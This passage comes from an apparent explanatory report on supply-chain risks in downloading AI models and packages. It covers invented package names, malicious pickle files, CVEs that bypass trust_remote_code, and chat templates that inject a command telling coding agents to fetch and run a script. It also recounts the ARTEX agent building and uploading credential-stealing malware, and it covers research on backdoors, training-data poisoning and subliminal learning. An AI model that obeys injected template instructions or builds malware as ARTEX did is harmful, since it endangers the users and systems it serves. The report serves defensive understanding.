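| Lowest rate for any model | 3.59% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Language with more invented names | JavaScript | Python |

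The large gap between commercial and open models has disappeared, at least for the one open-weight model Churilov tested, but the best models have not improved. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines instead of asking the models which packages their code needed. Import lines can mislead because a package's import name may differ from its install name, as with PIL and Pillow. Earlier versions of his paper counted some correct imports as invented packages, and his rates fell by about a fifth when he removed them and checked every name against the live registries. The models may also have seen the old prompts in training, which would make them look better than they are.

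All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of four AI companies. Churilov estimates that a search like his costs about $1,160, and registering the names is free.

Few people seem to have tried registering the package names that models invent. Of the 2,282 names that did not exist when a model produced them, 25 had been registered about six months later. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not open the other 22. He had sent his list of shared names in confidence to PyPI's security team and the security firm Socket, but he accidentally put it online the next day, and it stayed there for six months. This let him test whether publishing such names leads people to register them. In his main comparison, outsiders registered none of 87 published names and two of 101 similar unpublished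 ones. With groups this small, he could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

These figures give a rough estimate of the risk. If 5% of the packages a model suggests do not exist, and somebody registers 1.1% of those names within six months, about one suggestion in 1,800 leads to a package registered after the model invented its name. If we count only the one confirmed case of malware, the rate is about one in 46,000. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single case and treats all invented names as equally common, whereas a sensible attacker would register the most frequent ones. Even so, the insurer's two engineers are unlikely to meet this attack in a year's work, while a company whose tools install 10,000 suggested packages a day would meet it about every five days.

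Checking that a suggested package exists before installing it is not enough, because an attacker may have registered the name. Raj and Sahu tested small coding models that run on a user's own computer and found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI as poor imitations of well-known projects. A poor imitation may be harmless, but the models Churilov tested suggested at least 23 names under which PyPI or npm had previously found and removed malware.

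### When an agent does the choosing

A person who copies a suggested install command has a chance to question the package name before running it, but coding agents can remove that chance. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts coding tools into six levels by what they may do without permission. At the first level where tools can run commands, they can install packages themselves, but a person supervises the session and approves the risky steps. At the next level, the person approves only the finished work, such as a proposed change to the company's code.

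That approval comes too late to stop a malicious package, because packages can run code during installation. By the time an engineer at the insurer notices an odd name in the agent's proposed change, the package has already run on a company machine, with access to any passwords the agent could use.

Agents also handle failure differently from people. A person who tries to install a package that does not exist may see the error and search for the right one. Jha and colleagues describe how an agent's software passes error messages back to the model, which revises its work and tries again. An agent that keeps trying plausible names will stop at the first one that is registered, and an attacker may have registered it.

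However, an agent with access to the registry can look a package up before suggesting it, which Churilov notes could eliminate invented names. He did not test agents, so it is unclear which effect is stronger. Looking packages up would do little about look-alikes, since the fake Privacy Filter had a convincing description and a high download count.

Agents have started to publish malicious components too. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a report by the security company JFrog on a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, uploaded on 24 November 2026. The name suggested a variant of Meta's Llama, but the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested it. A person was directing the agent, but JFrog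 could not identify who. Ofonagoro's *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (2026) reports that another security company, Check Point, had described criminals using ARTEX agents to steal credentials and signing certificates earlier that month.

In the first attempt, the agent tested the program on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, and the program posted the agent's own keys and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, under a different name, published another model, which contained no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no victims.

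This campaign did no known harm, and its operator was careless, but registries should worry about how easily someone could try again. An agent can write a description, upload the files, test them and start over under a new name within an afternoon, and one person can run many agents. Hugging Face dealt with 13 repositories in a day, but RubyGems had to close registration when OpenAI's agents flooded it with packages in May.

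### Checking before the download

Registries can help by showing who controls a name. Some mark accounts held by organisations they have verified, and npm lets an organisation own a prefix under which nobody else can publish. Four of the 16 JavaScript names that all five of Churilov's models invented begin with the prefix of Ember, a web framework, so attackers cannot register them. PyPI has no such prefixes, but it bans some names and treats certain variant spellings as the same name. Its security team told Churilov that outsiders could still register 41 of the more than 100 Python names on his original list.

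Checking for a verified account, not just reading the model's name and description, would have been enough to tell OpenAI's Privacy Filter from the fake. Verification doesn't protect users from someone who has stolen a member's login. Users also have to know what a mark certifies, as the green tick on Vertex AI showed. Signatures can go further because they tie a publisher to a particular file.

A company can also keep its own copies of the components it uses on an internal server, called a mirror, instead of downloading them from a public registry each time. Unit 42 recommends this for sensitive systems, with a thorough scan of every model before it is added. If the insurer had copied the legal model while the developer still owned the account, it would not matter who registered the name later.

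The mirror has to be the only source, though. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that if an outsider publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as a company's internal package, the installer may take the public one without warning. A mirror also does not protect against look-alikes if it automatically fetches any new name an engineer requests, because it will then store the attacker's package just as it would the real one.

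Companies combine mirrors with allow-lists, which name the components that staff and their tools may install, and the installer blocks everything else. An allow-list stops an invented name unless someone approves it, and it gives a person a reason to look closely at a name like Open-OSS before anything runs. If the list records only names, it does not protect against a stranger who takes over an abandoned name and publishes a model under it. To prevent that, the list must also record the exact version the company approved.

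A list can also include a waiting period for new components. A rule against anything less than a week old would probably have kept out the fake Privacy Filter, and would have kept out JFrog's 13 repositories, which lasted less than a day. But a week is not always long enough. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly identical malware, which another account had uploaded 13 days before HiddenLayer's report. Five of them were named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

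The main drawback of an allow-list is the work of maintaining it. Each package the insurer adds may bring in a dozen transitive dependencies, and someone has to approve those too. If approval takes a fortnight, engineers will find ways around it. Coding models can do some of the checking, but they still make many mistakes. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell their own invented package names from real ones more than 75% of the time. The models were also asked only whether a package existed, and that check doesn't help once an attacker has registered the invented name.

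Jha and colleagues find that most of the defences proposed for coding agents rely on a model's judgement in this way. An allow-list enforced by the installer or the network works regardless of what the agent decides, as long as the agent cannot edit the list. If the insurer's agent tries to install a package that is not on the list, the installation stops and an engineer can ask what the package is for.

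## Model files that run code

Suppose the insurer's engineers have found the right account, and the model is on their allow-list. They still have to load it, which means turning the downloaded files into a working model in the computer's memory. With some file formats, loading the model can also run code that a stranger has put in the files.

### How Python saves a model

While a program runs, a model exists in memory as thousands of linked objects, such as layers, weight tables and settings. Saving the model turns these objects into a single sequence of bytes, a process called serialization, and loading it rebuilds the objects from those bytes.

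Python's built-in tool for this is pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and Python carries them out one at a time. A short file might tell Python to make an empty list, add three numbers to it, fetch a class called Layer from a library, create a Layer from the list and return it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the part of Python that carries out these instructions as a virtual machine with its own instruction set.

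Pickle uses instructions because some objects can't be rebuilt from their values alone. For instance, an object might keep its weights in a second file and need to reopen that file when it is loaded. The object's code can therefore name a function for Python to call during loading, and pickle stores the function's name and arguments in the pickle file.

However, pickle places almost no limit on which function a file can name, and Python has a standard one that runs operating-system commands. A malicious file can use it to run a command while the model is loading, before anyone has asked the model a question, and with all the privileges of the insurer's assistant. Pickle works this way by design. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that pickle's documentation warns against loading untrusted files. Researchers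 have publicised the danger since 2011.

A malicious file need not contain a model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed Qwen model that was a 10.2 KB pickle file with no real weights. Loading it opened a connection that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. The file stayed on the site for three days and had 108 downloads. Each of the site's scanners had either found no issue or not yet finished.

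### A file that holds only numbers

Loading weights doesn't require this flexibility. For each table of weights, a program needs the table's name, its dimensions, the number of bytes per value and the position in the file where the values start. A table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns at two bytes per value occupies 33,554,432 bytes. The program copies those bytes into memory without looking up any function named in the file, then moves on to the next table.

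Hugging Face released Safetensors, a format that stores weights as data, in September 2022. Kellas and colleagues consider it secure and note that it has passed independent security audits. GGUF followed in August 2023. It also stores weights as data, but a GGUF file can include the chat template and other settings, so a single download is enough to run the model.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but it counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference suggests that people publishing new models have mostly moved away from pickle, while many of the older models that still dominate downloads use it. Because the samples differ,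 the two figures don't show a decline in pickle's overall share.

Converting a model to Safetensors does not always remove the pickle file either, because publishers often keep it alongside the new one. Alibaba releases its Qwen3 models in Safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned variants with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. The insurer's legal model could easily include such a file, since its developer may have published whatever the training software saved.

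### What the safe format leaves open

A model's weights file contains numbers but not the code that uses them. The loading software uses the configuration file to find that code in a library the insurer has already installed. If a model has an unusual design, the library has no code for it, so the publisher supplies the code in a Python file in the repository. The safetensors format does not restrict what that file does. The fake Privacy Filter's malicious code was in a Python file beside the model.

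The configuration file can be dangerous even without extra code, because it determines which parts of the library run and with what values. Digregorio and colleagues give an example from Keras, another deep-learning framework, whose model format is meant to be safe. In early 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw that let a model in this format run any code an attacker chose while Keras was loading it, even in safe mode. Hugging Face added a rule to detect the attack, but weeks later some of the other scanners on its site still missed it.

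A flaw in the software that runs chat templates can let a template run code on the user's machine. Pillar Security (2025) warned that even without such a flaw, an edited template could add instructions to the prompt only when the user's question met some condition, so casual testing would miss them. The firm reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home, and says that neither treated it as a vulnerability in its own product, which left users to check templates themselves.

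People can at least read a template, which is usually a page or two of text, and most repackaged models reuse an existing one. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* counted over 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, of which only about 2,600 had distinct templates. The insurer's engineers could read the templates for all their models in an afternoon. They would need to read the template in each downloaded file, because it can differ from the one on the model's web page.

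### The trust_remote_code switch

Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, trust_remote_code, for repositories that include their own Python code. It is off by default. When a library finds custom code with the setting off, it stops and shows an error that links to the code and explains how to turn the setting on. The user is supposed to read the code before turning it on.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, July 2026) described ways around the setting in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library has about 7 million downloads a month. Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. The first downloaded the repository and checked it for custom code. The second read the downloaded files again, worked out which code the model needed and ran it. Because only the first stage enforced the setting, an attacker could get code past it by making the second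 stage find something the first had not.

| Flaw | Severity out of 10 | How code got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The two stages used different rules to recognise custom code |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The repository changed after the check and before the rest of the download |
| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check examined a different repository, or never ran because the model was already on the user's disk |

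(A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability.)

The second flaw depended on timing. The library fetched and checked the configuration file, then fetched everything else in a separate request about 0.3 seconds later. A change made to the repository in that interval would escape the check. If 10,000 people a day downloaded a model for the first time, spread evenly over the day, one change would catch somebody about once in 29 attempts. An attacker would be unlikely to hit a particular company this way, but one who controlled a popular repository could keep trying.

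Zaban and Shani class all the flaws as a gap between the time of the check and the time of use. That description fits CVE-2026-45804 exactly and the others more loosely. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to the check's location, which was in the download step rather than the step that loads code. In both explanations, the check and the load read the repository separately, with no guarantee that they read the same files. A reliable check has to examine the exact code that will run, immediately before it runs.

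Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers moved the check to that point. Zaban and Shani reported two of the flaws on 19 March and date the fix to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* dates it to 1 May. Anyone still using an older version in July was exposed to an attack whose details the researchers had already published.

The insurer's assistant works with text, so it would use a related library called Transformers. Zaban and Shani found a similar problem there, which affects users who have turned the setting on. An engineer might read a repository's code, find it harmless and allow it to run. In some cases, the library could then fetch a newer version that nobody at the insurer had read, print a warning and run it anyway. The engineer could avoid this by pinning the repository.

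### Five files in 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, the security group malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It read 572,184 chat templates without running any of the models and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The five models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model*, 2026).

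One account, Mir2k, had published two models with a Windows program attached after the weights. The program could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the models worked normally. Four days after creating the repositories, the attacker changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command. If a user pasted the command into Windows, it would unpack and start the hidden program. The second account, timdedid, had three models aimed at coding agents. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake instruction telling the agent to download and run a script.

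Loading these models did not infect anyone. The first attack worked only if a person pasted the command, and the second only if an agent had permission to run commands. People who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template that led users to start it. The number of victims is therefore lower than the 2,428 downloads, and could be very small. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* (黃) reports that the models were downloaded 2,807 times before Hugging Face removed them, and that all were gone by 29 November.

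Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 650,000. This is decent evidence that these particular tricks were rare on that day, and it should reassure a company that uses well-known models from verified accounts. But the attackers advertised the models as "uncensored", meaning they would answer requests that ordinary models refuse, and someone who searches for such models is much more likely to find a malicious one than someone who picks a repository at random.

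The count also leaves out whatever Hugging Face had already removed. Mir2k's repositories lasted about a week. If that is typical, five malicious repositories online on one day would correspond to roughly 260 over a year. The scan also could detect only the kinds of malicious code it was designed to detect. If it caught half of the malicious models on the site, the true total was ten, and if it caught 1%, 500. We can't tell from the five cases which figure is closer, because the models it missed may look quite different.

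Other counts vary enormously, mostly because they measure different things.

- In 2024 the security company Protect AI found over 3,000 malicious files on Hugging Face, according to OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024).
- Ferra.ru's *Hugging Face* reports on a study by JFrog that found about 100 models with hidden harmful actions. JFrog judged only ten of them truly malicious, and most of the rest seemed to be demonstrations.
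- *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit, claims 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. It includes templates that only change what the model tells the user.
- Days after malspark's scan, JFrog found 201 model repositories and 3,501 small applications that attackers had created to promote fake game cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The malware itself was on another website, so a scan of model files would have found nothing.

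### Scanners, restricted loaders and isolation

A company that has to use pickle files can scan them before loading, restrict what the loader may do, or monitor the model as it runs. Researchers have tested all three approaches, but each team built its own tool and reported that its tool performed best.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious models caught | Honest models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
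| **Kellas and colleagues: 84 malicious and 252 honest models** | | | |
| ModelScan | Scans the file | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Watches the model load | 52.4% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Allows a fixed list of functions | 100% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 100% | 20.2% |
| **Qin and colleagues: 92 malicious and 959 honest models** | | | |
| ModelScan | Scans the file | 91.6% | 4.9% |
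| PickleScan | Scans the file | 100% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Scans the file | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Scans the file, then asks a language model | 100% | 0.7% |
| **Digregorio and colleagues: 31 demonstration attacks, 77,974 real models and 334 from the PickleBall collection** | | | |
| MOAT | Watches the model load and run | 100% | 0% |

In the second group, the rates cover only the files each scanner could analyse. ModelScan could not analyse about a fifth of the files. If we count those failures as misses, it caught about 76 of the 92 malicious models, or 83%.

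Most scanners look for the names of functions that attackers use, but harmless models use some of the same functions. Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular recent repositories. The site had marked 2,998 of them "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of models that locate objects in pictures.

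False alarms matter a lot when real attacks are rare. Suppose one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious (an invented figure). With PickleScan's rates from the table, about one warning in 288 would be correct. An engineer who checked the first 50 and found nothing would probably stop reading them. With DITTO's rates, about one warning in eight would be correct.

DITTO does better because it looks at what a file does with a suspicious function as well as the function's name. It works through the pickle instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then gives the relevant steps to a language model, which judges whether they look like ordinary loading. This takes about four seconds a file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the others. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano, an older and smaller model, replaced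 DeepSeek's, but it made no mistakes with a small Gemini model.

Attackers can evade scanners, and researchers have done so repeatedly.

PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, allows a short list of functions and refuses everything else, whether or not the file is malicious. In the test, it blocked every malicious file but also more than a third of the harmless ones. A false alarm is more disruptive here than with a scanner, because the model doesn't load. The developers of Flair, a language-processing library, turned the restriction off in their own code because their models would not load with it on, which left their users without its protection.

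PickleBall is designed to make the restriction more practical. It reads the source code of the library a model was made for, identifies the functions a genuine model of that type needs, and allows only those. The analysis takes less than 30 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. In the test, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 Flair models, where PyTorch's loader had loaded none, but it loaded only 15 of the 51 newer YOLO models.

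PickleBall's perfect score against malicious files deserves some caution. Qin and colleagues later found that one of the 84 files was harmless, so PickleBall had blocked 83 attacks and one harmless model. Even if future attacks were a random draw from the same kinds of file, blocking 83 out of 83 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3.5%, but real attackers would study the tool first. Kellas and colleagues say that someone might be able to build an attack out of the functions PickleBall allows, although they know of no case.

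MOAT monitors what a model does to the computer, such as opening files, starting programs or connecting to the network, so it can work with any file format. Models do few of these things, and what they do is predictable at each stage, so MOAT treats anything outside the expected list as suspicious. ModelTracer allows everything except a list of suspicious actions, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tools' results. Both tools have to run the model to monitor it, so the insurer would need to run it on an isolated machine with no contracts, passwords or network access that an attacker could use. MOAT detects only attacks on the computer, not harmful behaviour that a model learned in training, such as giving a false summary of a contract.

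A company can avoid most of this work by accepting only Safetensors files, which contain no pickle instructions to scan or restrict. This takes little effort when the publisher already offers the model in that format. Otherwise, someone has to open the pickle file once to convert it, preferably on the isolated machine. The insurer can get both of its downloaded models as Safetensors files. If the legal model comes with a pickle file of old training settings, the engineers can delete that file unopened because the assistant doesn't need it.

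## Faults inside the weights

If the insurer accepts only Safetensors files and never runs a repository's own code, loading the legal model will not harm the machine. An employee who uses the model can still get a false answer, such as that a policy has no exclusions when it has six. A scanner for hostile code will not detect this fault, because it is in the values of the weights.

### No line to correct

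If the PDF reader drops the last column of a table, an engineer can find the line of code that counts columns, correct it and add a test for wide tables. When a model misreads a clause, there is no such line to correct, because the answer is calculated from eight billion numbers, most of which also affect the answers to other questions. The engineer can train the model further on corrected examples, but this may change other answers too, and the only way to find out is to test it on more questions. A signature doesn't help either, because it only verifies that the numbers haven't changed since they were signed.

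A tester has almost no chance of finding a backdoor's trigger by accident. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens (the pieces into which a tokenizer splits text) from a vocabulary of 150,000, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 quadrillion, possible sequences. Trying them all at 1,000 a second would take about 107,000 years.

The trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which it consisted of short strings scattered through a conversation, and other research in which it was the act of fine-tuning the model. The insurer would set off the second type of backdoor by giving the model its last round of training.

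### What counts as a backdoor

Let f be the model that honest training would have produced, and g the backdoored one. Let T(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(x) be the output the attacker wants. In the ideal case:

- when T(x) = 0, g(x) = f(x);
- when T(x) = 1, g(x) = a(x), which differs from f(x).

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a looser version of the first condition. It assumes that the buyer accepts any model that reaches a certain accuracy on their private test data. This is more realistic, because even two honest training runs rarely produce identical models. Attackers can usually tolerate some failures on the second condition as well.

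### The stop sign with a sticker

Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a network that sorted American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied training images, added a small sticker to the signs, relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits and added the copies to the training data. The sticker was about the size of a Post-it note and showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They did not change the network's design, so a buyer would not have found the backdoor by checking its structure.

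The network without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly, and the one with the yellow-square backdoor 89.3%. But when a stop sign had the yellow square on it, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign 90.3% of the time. The network with the flower backdoor classified 90.2% of clean signs correctly and misclassified 93.7% of stop signs with the flower sticker. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

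They then considered a user who downloads the American network and retrains it to recognise Swedish signs. As is common practice, the user keeps the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and retrains only the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
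| The backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| The backdoored network, strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

For the last row, the researchers found groups of neurons in the early layers that responded only to the trigger, and multiplied the weights leading into them by 20. This network was 25 points worse than the honestly trained one on signs with the trigger. It also lost more than four points on clean signs, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

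The backdoor that survived was much weaker than the original. When the trigger was present, the American network had misread stop signs as speed limits nine times out of ten, while the Swedish one only made more mistakes, and the experiment did not show that an attacker could still choose which ones. The neurons that detected the trigger were in layers the buyer had kept, and retraining every layer might have damaged them more. However, people reuse a model to keep most of what it has learned, so they have good reason to retrain as little as possible.

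### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

Researchers have since developed many ways to hide backdoors and to find them. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a highly skilled defender cannot always detect a backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the model to approve an application it would otherwise refuse by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

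To define "undetectable", let h be a classifier from the honest training procedure and h′ one from the malicious procedure. A detector D is any program that examines a classifier and answers 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean", and whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such D, the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|

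is too small to matter. In other words, no detector that could finish in a reasonable time does noticeably better than guessing.

The strength of this guarantee depends on the detector's access to the model. A black-box detector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while a white-box detector also gets a full description of the model, including its weights.

The black-box result applies to any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security already relies on. The attacker adds a check for a valid signature hidden in the fine detail of the input. If the signature is there, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ.

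In the white-box result, the backdoor stays hidden even if the bank receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. This result is more surprising but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple types of model whose training starts by drawing random numbers. The attacker uses the right data and training procedure, but draws the numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. Finding the pattern would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

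Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume a backdoor is possible. Their proofs support this, but they don't show that every real backdoor escapes detection. The white-box proof does not cover the large networks behind current language models, and the black-box construction isn't guaranteed to fool someone who reads the weights. The proofs also assume that the attacker controls the training process. Someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data has much less control, and the researchers note that existing defences suggest such attacks would probably not be undetectable in the paper's strict sense.

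The paper also considers ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company used them, but this doesn't work if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise in designing the training. It could add random noise to each application to disrupt the attacker's tiny change, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change. The bank could also train the model a little more, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoor can survive this.

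### Two hundred and fifty documents

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and more for a larger model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each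 combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with a passage from an ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and models of every size trained with 250 poisoned documents showed increases of over 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

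A larger model sees more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. In these experiments the two effects roughly cancelled out. When the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. The insurer therefore can't assume that a few bad entries in the university's dataset are harmless just because the rest are good.

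The study's models differ greatly from the ones people download. After the main training, developers put a model through several more rounds, known as post-training, to make it a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would remain after post-training. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Making a model produce gibberish is also of little use to most attackers, and a more complicated behaviour might require more poisoned documents.

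*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills part of the gap. Its models learned to turn requests into operating-system commands, and the poisoned ones were meant to give the attacker's command when a trigger was present. The backdoor survived full clean post-training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights with one design of poisoned document, but was much weaker with another. On benchmarks taken after the main training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean ones 58.3%, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no reason for suspicion. Without the trigger, the poisoned models gave the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share used for Souly and colleagues' largest model, so nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can produce a backdoor that lasts through post-training.

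### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, because this is cheaper than collecting human writing. They call this distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a trait from its teacher even when the output is unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning.

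In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work with downloadable models because OpenAI had withdrawn the fine-tuning service used in the original study's main experiments. They told a teacher model in its system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, that it loved a certain animal. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers, discarded any output that was not a properly formatted list, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the lists. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal.

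With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, students named the teacher's animal as their favourite more often than the control did for most animals, but less often for dogs, elephants and tigers. The effect was stronger with politicians. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists of numbers from the control's, but it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

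The effect varies a lot between models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. It also seems to depend on the teacher and student being made from the same base model. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student made from the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% at counting letters. A student made from Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, even though Nemotron could learn the task when trained on it directly.

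One hypothesis is that words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. If the entanglements differ between base models, that would explain why traits pass between models that share a base, though this condition may not be absolute. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects.

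Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher model can pass on a backdoor as well as a harmless trait such as a favourite animal. They trained the teacher to answer in French whenever a question mentioned a woman's name. Student models trained only on the teacher's number lists then answered in French 23.5% of the time when a question included one of those names, and never when it included a man's name or no name. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students.

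This took considerable help from the experimenters. They kept the half of the number lists most characteristic of the teacher, and they trained the students on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which a published dataset would not normally include. When a student saw only the numbers, the experiment needed 50 times as much data, 4.5 million lists, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. An attacker could in principle poison the university's dataset this way, but adding plain wrong answers or a few hundred triggered examples would be far easier.

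Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a broader challenge in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, it multiplies two thin tables, 4,096 by r and r by 4,096, and adds the scaled result to the original. If r, called the rank, is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

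Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning rises and then falls as the rank increases. In one series, the share of answers naming the wolf rose from 1.0% at rank 2 to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. Without the prompt at test time, the rank-32 student named the wolf in 12.9% of answers, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

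The effect is fragile, but LoRA is widely used, and the paper's title may be too strong. Hu and colleagues produced subliminal learning in models that had shown none, in one case by training only the table that turns tokens into numbers. They sometimes recovered the teacher's trait from the dataset even though the student had not picked it up. The same data might therefore change the behaviour of one developer's model but not another's.

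The detection method SALVE looks for the system prompt that would make the base model most likely to produce the dataset. It first finds a set of numbers that works as such a prompt, then asks the model to put them into words and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with four animals, SALVE recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while the best rival method did so in seven. SALVE is less reliable when the teacher's bias doesn't come from a prompt.

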